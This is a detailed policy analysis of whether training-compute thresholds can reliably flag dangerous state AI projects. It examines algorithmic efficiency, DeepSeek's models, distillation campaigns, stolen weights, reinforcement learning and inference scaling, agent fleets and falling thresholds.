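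The evidence on data is less favorable to a trigger. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection helps small models most, because they have little capacity to spare for poor text. Ho points out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is a more likely explanation than scale. Good data can be expensive to produce, but a small hidden project could use a dataset that someone else has published.

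### Why the largest clusters may still lead

Better algorithms help large developers too, as Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They describe an access effect, in which more actors can afford to train a model of a given capability, and a performance effect, in which every actor gets more capability from the compute it already has. Developers with the most compute therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, even as older capabilities spread to more actors.

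By this formula, if two developers use equally good methods and neither adds chips, the one with n times as much compute would be ahead by ln(n)/ln(r) years. A tenfold advantage would give a lead of about 25 months at r = 3, 15 months at r = 6 and just under 7 months at r = 60. If both instead increase their compute fivefold each year, roughly the recent rate for the largest training runs, the lead at r = 3 shrinks to 10 months.

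*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period studied and drove most of the progress there, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry added a factor of 7.5. It also estimates that the compute needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over the same period.

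Because of the performance effect, a compute trigger remains partly useful to a state that mainly fears its rival will get ahead. The developers with the most compute are the most likely to run a project that gains overwhelming power before anyone can respond. The state could therefore watch its rival's largest clusters and worry less about small sites that were catching up with last year's models. But a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP can't single out the largest projects for long while the largest runs keep growing.

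The argument is much weaker when the danger is a particular capability, whoever reaches it first. If models above some level can automate AI research, a second project that reaches this level may be dangerous too. The advantage from a lead in compute might also be limited. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a model in which one developer's spending on training compute grows exponentially while another's stays constant. On any measure with a maximum score, the first developer approaches the maximum sooner, but the second eventually gets close enough that the difference hardly matters. Nobody knows whether the military value of AI has such a limit.

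Large differences in method can also outweigh a lead in compute. The "Secret Sauce" study finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. At that extreme, one developer could reach with 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP a capability that takes another 10^26 FLOP. A foreign analyst who ranked the two projects by compute would get the ranking wrong, even with exact totals for both.

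The most serious difficulty is that the performance effect works only if the leaders keep using their compute. If both countries obey a 10^26 FLOP limit, they stop using their largest clusters for bigger training runs, while a secret project that breaks the limit needs less compute each year to overtake them. A successful trigger would therefore weaken the effect that makes large clusters a good sign of who is ahead.

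### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, in January 2025. In his AI Frontiers essay, Arnold uses R1 as evidence that compute, chips and data centers can be poor guides to progress. DeepSeek developed R1 with much less money and infrastructure than American companies used for frontier models, and senior US officials from two administrations said they were surprised.

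The best-known figure, a training cost of about $5.6 million, comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3. The company multiplied 2.79 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, an export version of the H100, by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure covers only the official training of V3. It excludes salaries, the cost of buying chips, and earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. R1 came after V3, so the figure also excludes the extra training for R1, which DeepSeek later put at $294,000.

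Final training runs took between 10 and 23 percent of R&D computing at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied. DeepSeek's share is unknown, but if it fell in the same range, all the computing behind V3, including experiments, would have cost roughly $24 million to $56 million.

The reported compute is believable. V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each text fragment and was trained on 14.8 trillion fragments, which comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. To do that in the reported chip-hours, each H800 would have run at about a third of its peak 16-bit speed, which is normal. Scher and colleagues estimate R1's training compute at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

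Whether V3 broke the trend depends on which model it is compared with. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released 21 months earlier, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, six times as much as V3. If the two were equally capable, the compute needed for that level of capability fell by a factor of about 2.8 per year. V3 was the better model, so the real rate was higher, but it could easily have been within the published range.

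Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B gives a very different estimate. Llama came out only five months before V3 and took about 11 times as much compute for broadly similar benchmark results, a pace that would amount to a factor of nearly 300 over a full year. However, one critic of Scher's analysis says that Meta is widely believed to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The gap may therefore be due as much to Llama's inefficiency as to DeepSeek's improvements.

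DeepSeek's R1 came close to matching o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, a few months after o1's release. Ho finds this less mysterious if efficiency improves severalfold each year, especially if DeepSeek also trained on the outputs of other models. DeepSeek seems to have followed a fast trend that many observers had underestimated. It reached a level that OpenAI had already reached, which fits the access effect and doesn't contradict the performance effect.

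DeepSeek's V3 and R1 still would not have set off a fixed trigger at 10^25 FLOP, let alone 10^26. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 chips. That would take about 57 days and, at 1.45 kW per chip, about 3 MW of power. Outsiders can't reliably find a data center that small. A government might have learned more by estimating how many chips DeepSeek had for all its research than by watching for very large training runs.

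## Distillation and borrowed capability

DeepSeek also used R1 to teach smaller models. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model (the teacher) many questions, records its answers and any reasoning it shows, and trains another model (the student) to reproduce them. The student's FLOP count does not include the computation that the teacher's developer used to run experiments and train the teacher.

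According to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a teacher model can write new training material for a student model, supply step-by-step reasoning, remove errors from existing data, or grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. Distillation probably saves the most compute by letting the student skip trial and error, since the teacher may have needed many attempts to solve a hard problem and the student can copy the one that worked.

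### What R1 taught its students

DeepSeek trained one small model on 800,000 examples that its most powerful model had produced. The small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The table gives Epoch AI's figures for R1 and four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models trained on its output. AIME and MATH contain competition mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

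| Model | Parameters used per text fragment | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1. Training the largest student model on that many tokens once would take about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, by the usual rule of thumb. Sixteen H100s could do this in about 14 hours at 8-bit precision and 50 percent utilization. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow 130 times as much computation for post-training an existing model.

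The students also benefited from Alibaba's pretraining, which used about 18 trillion text fragments. Pretraining the largest student took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly as much as R1's total of 4 × 10^24. A rule that counted pretraining would therefore be a fair guide to the largest student's abilities. It would work less well for the 7-billion-parameter student, which took roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP in total. That is below the draft treaty's training limit of 10^24, although R1, its teacher, used four times that limit.

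The savings are harder to estimate for a broad range of skills. The R1 students needed several times less pretraining compute to reach a given GPQA score, but orders of magnitude less for MATH, and Epoch AI finds such a large difference suspicious. It also cites Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed similar-sized rivals after training on a sixth as much text. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound. It concludes that distillation can probably provide several-fold savings, but would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities.

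### How many months distillation is worth

Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. The Institute for Progress estimates that the lag would be 6.5 months longer without distillation. As ChinaTalk describes the method, the institute starts from the leading American companies' access to about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals, including what those rivals rent abroad. Past trends in compute and capability suggest that this advantage should give a lead of about 13 months. The institute then uses evidence such as the R1 students to estimate that distillation recovers half of that lead.

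80,000 Hours compares this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. Cutting the ratio from 16 to 4 halves the lead under the earlier formula for the value of a compute advantage.

The 13-month figure depends on how fast algorithms improve. If both countries' compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, a 16-fold compute advantage gives a lead of about 12 months. If efficiency instead grows tenfold, Ho's best guess, the lead is 8.5 months. That is barely longer than the measured lag, so little of the lag's shortness would need to be explained by distillation.

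Followers can also read about techniques that American companies have proved, steal secrets, or wait a few months and buy the same training data for much less. ChinaTalk calls all of this "drafting", after cyclists who ride in another rider's slipstream, and suspects that it is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months in total. The R1 experiments can't measure these other kinds of help, and mostly tested mathematics and science.

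The institute has published other figures that don't fit the same relation between compute and capability. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) put the American compute advantage at about tenfold and the current lead at about eight months. They cite a US industry estimate that countering distillation could extend the lead by about seven months. That would make a lead of about 15 months from a tenfold advantage, compared with 13 months from a 16-fold one. Hindustan Times quotes a similar estimate, that the gap could almost double without distillation, but it comes from Saif Khan, a co-author of the paper, so it isn't independent support.

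A direct test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Recent events are only a rough substitute. In autumn 2026 American companies made distillation harder, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* says the gap could grow to nine months, from between three and six. But Washington tightened the rules on renting chips around the same time, so a wider gap wouldn't show which change had caused it.

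### The accusations of 2026

In February Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its Claude models. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says it identified the developers from IP addresses, shared infrastructure and request metadata, and that some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

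Anthropic described this evidence but didn't publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. It also competes with the companies it accused and supports tighter export controls. But OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity by Chinese companies, as Toner (2026) told the US Senate. All three American companies treat this activity as a breach of their terms of service.

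CNAS cites an estimate that the February exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion text fragments. A third of this would be about 8 to 21 times the size of the worked examples used to train R1, which came to about 6.4 billion fragments, though CNAS says it would be larger by orders of magnitude. DeepSeek made less than 1 percent of the exchanges, so if they were of typical length, it collected fewer than 4 billion fragments. That could still have been useful, but it is weak evidence that DeepSeek's models depend mainly on Claude.

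Accusations of distillation grew during the year. In April a White House memorandum described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", mainly from China. By September Anthropic had reported more than 180 million messages from five Chinese companies over five months. According to ChinaTalk, Alibaba sent 151 million of them in a campaign aimed at software engineering and long tasks.

Some of the evidence comes from Chinese publications. Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patent applications and found that several institutions linked to the military had used the outputs of American models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026). Outsiders can check these documents, but the documents don't show how much distillation contributed to the leading commercial models.

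DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared in February. Tom's Hardware later reported that several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress. A critique from Fudan University objects that American companies are using the Frontier Model Forum, which they set up for safety research, to coordinate against Chinese competitors. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) wants policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict models.

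ByteDance's experience suggests that distillation helps. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company would not distill other developers' models and acknowledged that this was causing it to fall behind.

### Repairing the count

A regulator could add the teacher's training compute to the student's. For the 7-billion-parameter student, this would raise the total from about 8 × 10^23 to nearly 5 × 10^24 FLOP. But the rule would add the same 4 × 10^24 FLOP from R1 to the 1.5-billion-parameter student, despite its much lower scores, and to a hobbyist's model trained on a few of R1's published answers. All three would exceed a 10^24 limit. And because so much text on the internet now comes from AI, developers would have to declare some teachers for almost any new model.

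Counting only the computation that generated the training data avoids this problem. A recital in the EU's AI Act takes this approach, including synthetic data generation in a model's total. But generation adds very little to the total. It takes about two FLOP per parameter for each fragment of text, so R1 would need about 3 × 10^20 FLOP to write 4 billion fragments, less than the largest student needs to learn from them. Even 400 billion fragments from a model that used a trillion parameters for each one would take only 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Most of what the student borrows comes from the teacher's training, which this count leaves out.

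A foreign observer can't check either count, because a data center uses its chips the same way whether a person or a model wrote the training text.

The owner of a teacher model can instead restrict access to it. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for suspicious patterns of requests. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. It says the measures may cost it 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, and it expects attackers to find ways around them. Resellers still offer Claude in China through foreign accounts. Hiding the reasoning protects programming skills less, because customers can still see the code a model writes and the tools it uses.

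Washington can at least partly monitor this route, because the requests reach American companies. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, which a satellite could not have revealed. But a developer can spread its requests across several providers, and cloud companies' privacy promises may keep the model's owner from seeing them. Beijing has no comparable source of information about an American project that learns from an American company's unreleased model. Restricting access could also reduce what Washington can monitor, because American companies will no longer see what Chinese developers are trying to learn if those developers switch to Chinese teacher models.

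### Catching up and overtaking

None of the four R1 students in the table beat R1 on any of the three tests, but a student can surpass its teacher with further training. Code is especially suitable for this because developers can test whether it works. ChinaTalk notes that Chinese companies can train a student on code from an American model and then improve it through their own reinforcement learning. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) cites the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1 as evidence that distilled models are no longer always inferior, though one model's performance in one field doesn't show that distillation can produce an overall lead.

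Distillation helps followers more than leaders because a leader has no stronger outside model to copy. The leader can distill its own models into versions that need fewer chips, but this doesn't directly give it new abilities. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* paraphrases Zhang as saying that distillation can keep closing the gap but makes it "difficult to truly surpass" the frontier. Followers still need compute. Fist and colleagues argue that export controls limit the gains from distillation, because a student model learns less from a teacher much larger than itself.

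A bid for dominance requires abilities the rival doesn't have, and copying the rival's public models can't supply them. Distillation is therefore a smaller problem for a trigger aimed at the leader's largest training runs. Such a trigger might even restrain followers, because a leader that stopped advancing would give them less to copy. ChinaTalk similarly argues that if distillation and other borrowing are worth six months, and American companies delay new models by an extra six months, the balance between the countries may barely change.

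A single compute threshold would underestimate the capability of a developer that distills its rival's models. If distillation is worth a fourfold increase in compute, a Chinese run of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP could match an American one of 10^26. To catch both runs, Washington would need a lower threshold for China than for itself, which Beijing would be unlikely to accept. The right gap between the thresholds would also shrink as Chinese models caught up, and it would change whenever an American company changed the rules for access to its models.

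A follower could also use distillation to get close to the frontier and save its own compute for the final step, such as automating AI research. Until it took that step, a rival that watched only for large training runs would see a modest project.

### Open and stolen weights

A state that obtains a model's weights, the file containing its parameters, doesn't have to train the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open model. Mozilla, which promotes open models, estimates that the best ones trail closed models by about 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips to run.

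Theft could eliminate the lag, because a thief could take an unreleased model. Fist and colleagues say well-resourced states can already steal weights and that American companies can't currently prevent it. They expect foreign governments to prioritize stealing any model that could fully automate AI research. The thief would not have to train the model, so the gain would not trigger any limit on training runs. But a government that wanted thousands of copies to do research would still need the chips to run them.

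## Reinforcement learning and inference outside the training count

Running thousands of copies of a stolen model is inference, which a limit on training FLOP doesn't count. Developers who train their own models also depend on inference more than they used to, both during training and afterwards. The usual limits on training runs were set when pretraining accounted for nearly all the computation behind a model. This began to change in September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1.

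### How a model learns from its own attempts

Reinforcement learning on a language model repeats a short cycle:

1. The developer gives the model a batch of problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions or coding tasks.
2. The model writes several attempts at each problem, one text fragment at a time, just as it would for a customer.
3. A program scores the attempts, for example by running the code.
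4. The training software adjusts the model's parameters so that attempts with above-average scores become more likely and the rest less likely.
5. The updated model starts on the next batch.

Only the fourth step changes the model. Writing a fragment takes about two FLOP per parameter and learning from it takes about six, so if the model learns from every attempt, writing accounts for a quarter of the FLOP. But writing takes up much more than a quarter of the chips' time, because a chip writing text spends most of its time waiting for data from memory.

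Suppose the chips reach 5 percent of their peak speed while writing attempts and 30 percent while learning from them. Writing then takes two-thirds of the time. Developers may also discard attempts, for instance when every attempt at a problem succeeded and comparing them teaches the model nothing. If they discard three out of four, writing takes 57 percent of the FLOP and 89 percent of the time. These utilization rates are illustrative, but both examples give an overall rate within the 5 to 20 percent that Denain and Wu assume for reinforcement learning, compared with 15 to 35 percent for pretraining. Their appendix uses a lower range for reinforcement learning, 1 to 10 percent.

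### How quickly reinforcement learning grew

Until 2024, most language models took about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI then increased the post-training share quickly. The Decoder reports that OpenAI says it used ten times as much compute to train o3's reasoning as o1's, four months after releasing o1. At that pace, post-training compute would grow from a hundredth of pretraining compute to the same amount in eight months.

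xAI seems to have reached that point with Grok 4 in July 2025. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative cites a report that xAI used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. He puts Grok 4's post-training at about 10^26 FLOP. An even split of Epoch AI's total for the model would give 2.5 × 10^26. By either figure, post-training alone was enough to reach the threshold in California's law.

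The coding company Cursor disclosed that its Composer 1.5 model took more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining the underlying model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). That source is a marketing blog. It also claims that the same is now true of frontier laboratories in general, which is much more than this one case can support.

Reinforcement learning compute can't keep growing tenfold every four months, because once it makes up half of a training run, another tenfold increase makes the whole run 5.5 times larger. In September 2025 Epoch AI thought the pace could last little more than a year. After that, reinforcement learning compute could only keep growing if total training compute grew too, and that growth would show up more clearly in a FLOP count.

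### Why GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5

While post-training was still a small part of total training compute, OpenAI could greatly improve its models without larger training runs. Epoch AI notes that o1 did far better than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, on science and mathematics tests without using much more training compute.

Each generation of GPT before GPT-5 took about 100 times as much training compute as its predecessor. Continuing that trend would have required about 10^27 FLOP to pretrain GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier that year, though the exact totals are uncertain.

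Epoch AI estimates that the new post-training methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a developer who would once have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with $20 million of pretraining and the same post-training budget, about a ninth of the total cost. Epoch AI had limited data for this estimate, and the saving varies by benchmark, but a tenfold saving is large enough to explain how a smaller run could produce a better model.

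OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as big as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because Anthropic's models were better at coding and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023. Reinforcement learning on a larger model also needs more compute for experiments, and the developer has to prepare enough good problems for the model to practice on.

A trigger set between the training compute of GPT-5 and that of GPT-4.5 would have flagged GPT-4.5 and missed GPT-5, the stronger model. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, while the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fivefold per year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth exceeded three times GPT-4's compute but didn't clearly outperform its rivals.

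An observer watching OpenAI's chips would have seen its total use of compute rise as its models improved, even though the final training run became a worse guide to its progress. Based on press reports of the company's projections, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. It thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

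Less is known about later models. Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, claim that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. If so, an observer counting only new pretraining runs would have counted none for these models. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training had become too large to expand without much more compute and OpenAI was adding chips. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but there seems to be no reliable public estimate of its training compute to test the prediction against.

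### Spending more compute on each answer

A developer or customer can also get better results from a finished model by using more inference compute. A model can reason for longer, writing out intermediate steps and checking them before it answers. It can attempt the same problem many times. If each attempt independently has a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is:

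1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92 percent

This helps only if someone can recognize the correct attempt, so it works best for tasks such as programming, where tests can check the answer. A third method is to run many agents in parallel, which can divide a large project among themselves. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives approximate readings from the measured curve for longer reasoning that OpenAI published when it announced o1. Giving o1 100 times as much inference compute raised its accuracy on the AIME mathematics test from about 20 to 80 percent. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised accuracy only from about 33 to 66 percent.

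The curve is roughly straight on a logarithmic compute scale, so each tenfold increase in inference added about 30 percentage points. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning would need about 10,000 times as much compute to match the gain from 100 times as much inference. The rounded readings imply a factor closer to 4,000, so small errors in reading the chart can change such estimates substantially. Epoch AI also warns that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis and that better training methods have probably made reinforcement learning more efficient since then.

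Scaling reinforcement learning and scaling inference also depend on each other. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning helps largely by teaching a model to make good use of longer outputs. A developer that trains a model this way must pay for those longer outputs each time somebody uses it.

### Ord's argument about governance

Ord argues that inference scaling weakens rules based on training compute. He cites research suggesting that ten times as much inference can improve performance as much as three to ten times as much pretraining. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times as much inference and performs like one trained with 10^27. At the rates he cites, the equivalent training compute would be from about 8 × 10^25 to 10^28 FLOP if the gains continued over the whole range. The gains often level off after a few tenfold increases in inference, and Ord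 says raising the limit takes substantial research.

A government could be especially worried about a rival that spends heavily on inference for only a few problems. Giving every customer 100,000 times the usual inference would be too expensive, but a state could afford that for one weapon design or one question in AI research. A model that looked harmless in ordinary use might then perform much better on that problem.

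In other ways, inference scaling could make a sudden bid for dominance harder. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chips used to train a frontier model can afterwards run "millions" of copies of it. If each copy needs 100 times as much inference to reach the required ability, the same chips can run only 1 percent as many. The first systems to match human experts might cost more than the experts, which would give other governments more time to respond. Stealing a model's weights would also save less money, since the thief would still have to pay for inference.

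Epoch AI replies that these costs may not stay this high. In April 2025, an OpenAI model needed about 43 million output tokens (fragments of text) to reach about 27 percent accuracy on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, a newer model needed about 5 million. Each token cost more with the newer model, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that such costs generally fall by a factor of five to ten per year. It adds that benchmarks may overstate the decline, because small distilled models tend to do better on them than on other work.

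Epoch AI's reply is mainly about how fast AI will progress, but it also weakens the idea that expensive inference would give rival governments extra warning. If costs fell tenfold per year, two years of decline would offset a hundredfold increase in inference costs.

Ord doesn't recommend abandoning training thresholds. Models trained with more compute can also use inference scaling, so he expects the most capable models will still be ones that took a lot of compute to train. Barnett adds that if dangerous abilities require a lot of inference, only large clusters may be able to provide it. Under an agreement like the draft treaty, inspectors would already be monitoring those clusters.

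### Thousands of agents and no large training run

Automated AI research is the hardest case for a trigger based on training runs. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw their red line there, but AI research agents do their work through inference. A state could use an existing model to start automating research without adding to its count of training FLOP.

Suppose each AI agent in a fleet writes 50 tokens (text fragments) per second, and the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token. At two FLOP per parameter, each agent needs 10^13 FLOP/s. An H100 running at 10 percent of its peak 16-bit speed provides about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the fleet would need roughly one H100 for every ten agents.

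| Agents working at once | H100s | Power for the whole facility | Inference in one year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.15 MW | 3 × 10^23 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1.5 MW | 3 × 10^24 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 15 MW | 3 × 10^25 |
| 1 million | 100,000 | 145 MW | 3 × 10^26 |

The numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, since models differ in size and agents can spend much of their time waiting for tools. But they suggest that outsiders would struggle to find a fleet of 10,000 agents, while a fleet of a million would need a data center large enough to find easily.

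The fleet would probably need more chips than this, because AI research relies heavily on experiments. Each experiment might itself be a training run, but small enough to stay under any limit. If progress depends on large experiments, the extra chips will make the project easier to find. But Barnett thinks models capable of automating AI research could make rapid progress on algorithms through inference alone.

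The fleet would eventually have to train a successor, and a run-based trigger might detect that run. But by then the research Hendrycks and Khoja wanted to deter would already have happened. The agents might also have made training efficient enough to keep the successor below the threshold, or they might post-train the model they already had instead.

### Three ways to change the count

Scher and colleagues define a training run as any process that optimizes a model's parameters, including reinforcement learning and repeated self-play. They set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training because many models above their general limit of 10^24 FLOP are already freely available. They think governments can't stop people from using those models but can prevent large changes to them.

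Their limit on unmonitored clusters helps enforce this rule. At 10 percent utilization and 16-bit precision, 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^23 FLOP, while 10,000 would take 28 hours. A government watching from outside could not expect to notice such a short run, let alone identify it as post-training.

The limit might also be too high. The $294,000 that DeepSeek reported for R1's extra training corresponds to between 3 × 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, assuming $2 per chip-hour and 5 to 20 percent utilization. The draft treaty might therefore have allowed the training that turned V3 into a reasoning model, although the difference between Scher and colleagues' rounded totals for V3 and R1 suggests a higher figure. Any such limit would also need a rule for adding up successive runs, because a developer could otherwise split a long run into several permitted ones.

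A second fix is to count the compute from all stages of training together. Ord says that inference used during training counts toward the threshold in the EU's AI Act, so the total would include the attempts a model writes during reinforcement learning. Counting this inference would matter even more for a method he calls iterated distillation and amplification. In this method, a developer uses extra inference to improve a model's answers, trains a new model to give those answers directly, and repeats the process.

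Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by searching through possible moves, calling its neural network thousands of times, and then training the network to predict the results of the search. After 40 days its rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. The best human players were rated in the low 3,000s. Ord doesn't know whether the method would work for language models and says no laboratory had shown that it did.

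Cumulative counting gives a fuller total, but it wouldn't have put GPT-5 above GPT-4.5, because Epoch AI's comparison already includes post-training. Cumulative counting also leaves out inference after training. The European rules apply only when a company puts a model on the EU market, so a company could use a stronger model internally, for example to do AI research, without outside oversight.

Ord suggests another version with two thresholds. One would cover any model with more than 10^26 FLOP of pretraining, and the other would cover models above a lower level, such as 10^24, if post-training had prepared them to use a lot of inference. He acknowledges that this would make the rule less clear. A foreign observer could not apply the second threshold from outside, since it depends on how the developer trained the model.

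Of the three repairs, only a limit on FLOP/s covers inference after training. By the calculation above, the 10^19 FLOP/s limit that Miotti and colleagues propose for a data center would allow about 100,000 agents, and Aguirre's 10^20 limit would allow about a million. These would be very large research teams, so a speed limit meant to slow forbidden training runs may be much too high to constrain research by agents.

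Scher and colleagues' 16-chip limit would allow about 160 agents. It would also limit a cluster's memory to 1,280 gigabytes, which leaves little room for many agents on the largest open models, whose weights alone take up about a terabyte. But Scher and colleagues designed their agreement to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them. If a model that could cause catastrophic harm through inference already existed, they say, governments would need more invasive controls on inference as well.

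Under those controls, Barnett writes, inspectors could either look for forbidden work, such as AI research, or check that chips run only approved models. Both would require monitoring much smaller clusters than before, since a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Scher and Thiergart find it more promising to keep a model's weights inside one secure data center and watch that site closely. This would require the owner's cooperation and would come too late if someone had already stolen the weights.

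### Why cluster size still registers inference

A cluster's size measures its capacity, regardless of what the chips are doing. Under the earlier assumptions, a million agents in one data center would need about 145 MW whether they were writing chatbot replies or designing a new model. An outside observer could see that the site was large but would find it much harder to tell the two uses apart.

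Reinforcement learning can even be easier to see than pretraining with the same FLOP count, because it uses chips less efficiently. Completing 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes about 33,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization and 130,000 at 10 percent. The lower utilization raises the facility's power requirement from about 47 to 190 MW. A satellite analyst would see a site four times as large, a difference that a regulator looking only at the FLOP total would miss.

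But inference is also easier to spread out. Sites that pretrain a model together must exchange large updates to it, while agents can work together by sending text and code. A state could run a million agents at 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each, and every site would be below the size that outsiders can reliably find. Ord likewise expects that as inference becomes more important, governments will have more trouble tracking frontier models by watching the largest data centers. The state's 100,000 chips would still be part of the national stock, so a government looking for a dispersed fleet would have to count the rival's chips as well as watch the rival's largest data centers.

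## Whether thresholds must keep falling

A government that counts its rival's chips also has to set a limit on them, and the right limit changes as algorithms improve. If it sets a threshold at the compute needed to train a model that could automate AI research, and algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of r each year, the threshold has to fall by the same factor each year to keep matching that capability. Barnett reaches this conclusion for treaty thresholds.

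The conclusion that thresholds must keep falling assumes that the capability stays equally dangerous and that efficiency keeps improving for runs of the relevant size. It also assumes that the threshold starts close to the point of danger, since one set well below that point doesn't need to fall right away. Finally, it assumes that the government cares about every project that reaches the capability, because a government worried only about the leading project needs a different threshold.

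### When a line can hold still or rise

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) question the premise that a given model stays equally dangerous, and treat algorithmic progress as only an upper limit on how fast a threshold may need to fall. If defenses against cyberattacks improve, for example, a model that would be dangerous today may do less harm in two years, so the threshold could fall more slowly, stay where it is or even rise. But "upper limit" seems too strong, because if attackers gain more from AI than defenders do, weaker models become dangerous and the threshold has to fall faster than algorithmic progress alone would require.

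They also expect precautionary thresholds to rise as knowledge improves. Regulators often choose a threshold because models of that size might be dangerous, and they can raise it if experience shows otherwise. Finke describes an agreement that would raise its compute limit in steps as signatories met conditions such as approval by a council of AI safety experts.

Better algorithms would magnify the effect of any increase in the limit. At r = 3, tripling the limit over a year would have the same effect as raising it ninefold with today's algorithms.

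A threshold meant to identify the leader has to rise, because the largest training runs keep growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models would exceed different thresholds. It assumes that total AI compute will grow about 4.1-fold a year and that developers will keep dividing it between large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023. In April 2025, about 30 public models exceeded 10^25 FLOP and two exceeded 10^26. Kumar and Manning expect 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. In their median forecast, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. The forecast covers only released models, so it is of little use for estimating the number of secret state projects.

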